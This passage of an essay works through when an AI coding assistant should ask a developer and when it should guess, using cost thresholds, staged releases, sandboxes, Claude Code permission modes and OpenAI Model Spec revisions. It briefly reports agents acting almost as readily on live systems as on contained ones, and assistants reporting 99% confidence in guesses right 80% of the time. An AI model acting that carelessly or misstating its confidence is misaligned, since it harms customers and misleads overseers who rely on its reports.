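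Underestimating L is usually worse than overestimating it. Overestimating L leads to some needless questions, each of which wastes less than A, but an assistant that puts L at a tenth of its true value may guess when the expected loss is nearly 10A, which wastes up to 9A. When signs of L's size conflict, the assistant should normally go by the most serious one. But if a team marks half its code as critical, developers will get so many questions that they stop reading them.

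The agents in Ji and colleagues' experiment acted almost as readily on shared and live systems as on contained ones, so a team shouldn't rely on the model to detect the difference and adjust. An ordinary program could do part of this by checking whether an edit touches the payments folder or changes a database's structure, then giving the assistant the threshold for that kind of change.

### Several guesses in one task

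As in the earlier ten-step example, ten independent guesses at 95% confidence are all correct only about 60% of the time. That alone doesn't mean the assistant should stop and ask. Suppose each error takes 50 minutes to fix and the repair times simply add up. Each guess, including the tenth, then adds an expected 2.5 minutes of repair time, which is less than the 5 minutes a separate question takes.

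Asking all the questions in one message changes the result. If interrupting the developer takes 4 of the 5 minutes and answering takes 1, a message with n questions takes 4 + n minutes. Ten questions take 14 minutes, compared with an expected loss of 25 minutes from guessing. With two questions, the assistant should guess, because the expected loss is 5 minutes and the message would take 6. With three, it should ask, because the expected loss is 7.5 minutes and the message would take 7.

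Once the assistant has a good reason to interrupt, each extra question adds only the minute it takes to answer. If L, the time lost to a wrong guess, is 50 minutes, the assistant should include any question whose answer it is less than 98% sure of. It would need to be less than 90% sure to interrupt for that question alone.

The assistant should send the message before it builds on any of the guesses, as it would with a single question. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a single list that covers the dates, an assumed preference for non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a time limit for the bookings. The user can correct any item before the assistant spends money.

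People seem to read plans more carefully than individual requests. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but approve 97% of permission prompts. Some of the difference may be because a plan contains more decisions to disagree with. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each decision, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 decisions, even if they read plans no more carefully than prompts.

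An agent can't cover everything in one early batch of questions. It may find a gap only after it has started work, and an answer to one question can make five others irrelevant. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) explains that a rough request gets work started quickly, but somebody then has to review the result, explain what they meant and run the tests again. A complete specification avoids much of this but takes a lot of effort to write. For most work by agents, the article puts the lowest total effort somewhere between the two. An assistant could first settle the assumptions that many parts of the code will share, state the minor ones in its report, and interrupt again only when a wrong guess would take a lot of work to fix.

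### Lowering the cost of an error

A team can also lower L so the assistant can safely guess more often. The next table starts with the shared data format, assuming late repairs take barely longer than early ones, and applies one measure at a time. The assistant is 90% sure of its guess.

| Measure | L (minutes) | Threshold | Expected cost of guessing (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110.8 | 0.95 | 11.1 |
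| Small commits that halve repair times | 105.4 | 0.95 | 10.5 |
| A stated assumption that prevents 60% of the loss | 44.3 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| An independent test that catches 80% of errors bound for production | 30.6 | 0.84 | 3.1 |
| Release to 5% of customers first | 15.8 | 0.68 | 1.6 |

Without any of these measures, the assistant should ask. With any of the last three, guessing takes less time on average than the 5-minute question, not counting the work of the measure itself. A staged release takes more work to set up than a note takes to write, but it then protects every change that goes through it.

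Small commits do little here because most of L is damage to customers, which small commits don't reduce. They help more when repairs are slow and damage is low. For the internal function with slow late repairs, halving the repair times lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86. Small steps may also make errors less likely. Rathnasuriya and Yang suggest that when a task is beyond a model's ability, the system should split it into smaller tasks and check the intermediate results.

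The figure for staged release assumes that somebody notices every error while only 5% of customers have the new version. If people notice only half the errors in that time, L is 63.3 minutes and the threshold is 0.92. A wrong refund unit might easily go unnoticed if the trial lasts a day and the payout program runs once a week.

A more basic weakness of a higher threshold is that it stops only guesses the assistant reports low confidence in. Suppose an assistant reports 99% confidence in guesses that are right 80% of the time. If the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.98, these guesses still pass, and each still wastes 22 minutes on average. The staged release reduces this to about 3 minutes, even though the assistant's confidence stays at 99%. A team that doesn't trust its assistant's confidence should therefore put more effort into lowering L than into adjusting the threshold.

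Earlier detection may help less in practice than in these examples. When Facebook let engineers run some tests in their editors before submitting code for review, they got test results 90% sooner, and failures after the commit fell by more than 10%. That is useful, but well below the 80% catch rate in the table, which assumes a test aimed at the particular guess.

Running the agent in a sandbox, where its actions can't reach live systems, also lowers L. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also offers no protection once the team releases the code the agent wrote in it.

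### Current settings and guidance

Claude Code has several permission modes that determine what it can do without approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode requires the user's approval for most file edits, shell commands and network requests, while auto mode leaves that review to a classifier. A third mode automatically approves file edits, and in plan mode the agent proposes an approach before changing any code. Terminal users can switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab, according to Anthropic.

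On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that it remained optional for large companies at first, to give their administrators time to review the change.

These settings mostly address dangerous actions, so they can't replace an abstention threshold. Storing 2500 cents as 2500 in a column of dollars is an ordinary file edit. The mode that approves edits lets it through, a classifier that looks for destructive commands is unlikely to stop it, and a user in manual mode sees code that looks fine. Plan mode gives the user a better chance to catch the error if the plan mentions the unit.

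Some settings work as fixed rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, there are a few actions that Claude Code doesn't approve automatically, even in the mode that skips nearly all prompts. A team can also write "deny" rules, which Anthropic says block a tool in every mode. A deny rule on the command that drops a production table would protect the table however confident the model is.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) summarizes the part closest to an abstention rule. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action is expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent pays invoices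 automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

The invoice example fits the threshold formula well. A payment to the wrong account is always expensive, but the agent can be sure enough to pay as long as the details stay the same. New details could mean fraud, so the agent's confidence drops below the threshold while L stays about the same.

OpenAI doesn't give the model a number, though. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, describes the guidance on side effects as a set of considerations. The model should avoid irreversible actions and bad surprises, but balance this against finishing the task quickly and well. This approach can handle cases nobody foresaw, but teams can't easily predict when the assistant will ask. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges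 its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Who should set the costs

The developer who makes a request usually knows best how disruptive an interruption would be and what the code is for, but may not know which other programs read a column and doesn't pay for the customers' losses. The employer can estimate L better because it has records of past failures and is responsible for the damage. The vendor of the assistant can't see the shop's database or customers, so it can offer only a cautious default.

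Employers could reasonably set L for each kind of change and let developers set A. Developers could then raise the threshold for their own work but not lower it for payments code. Facebook similarly gave each stage of development a weight based on its own data about how long engineers spent on fixes, and checked the weights against past results. These weights count only engineers' time, so a team that copied the method would also have to account for harm to users.

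OpenAI divides authority in a similar way. According to Newsroom America, the company sets the outer limits, developers (the businesses that build on its models) direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. An employer that builds its own coding tool can therefore give it instructions that override those of its programmers.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October revision of the Spec moved the section on controlling side effects from root level, where nobody outside OpenAI could override it, to user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

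An employer that wants a rule to hold even when a programmer is in a hurry should therefore enforce it outside the conversation with the model, by using deny rules, limiting the agent's access to production, or restricting the available modes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, for example, explains how administrators can turn off auto mode for their whole organization.

### The case for a single threshold

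A team could reasonably object that separate thresholds for different kinds of change are too complicated. Estimates of L are rough, and the assistant may put a change in the wrong category. Developers can predict an assistant's behavior more easily if it always asks when its confidence is below 90%. A single threshold also needs less evidence, because each extra one needs its own set of graded tasks.

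How much worse a single threshold performs depends on the mix of work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks: 60 throwaway scripts, 30 internal functions, 9 changes to shared data formats and 1 irreversible deletion. The assistant is 92% sure about each, its confidence is accurate, and late repairs take barely longer than early ones. With any single threshold, the assistant either guesses on all 100 tasks or asks about all of them.

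| Policy | Expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Single threshold below 0.92: guess on every task | 954 |
| Single threshold above 0.92: ask about every task | 500 |
| Separate threshold for each kind of change | 124 |
| Single threshold below 0.92, but always ask before a deletion | 159 |

The deletion accounts for 800 of the 954 minutes in the first row. Handling it separately gives most of the benefit of four thresholds and requires no measurement. The remaining 35 minutes come from the nine data formats, where the assistant guesses when it should ask.

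A team that is just starting could therefore use one threshold for ordinary work and keep a short list of actions that the assistant must either do reversibly or ask about first. The team should next add a stricter threshold for shared data and payments. Separate thresholds for scripts and internal functions can wait until the team has data on its own repair times. In this example, they wouldn't save anything, because the assistant already guesses on both.
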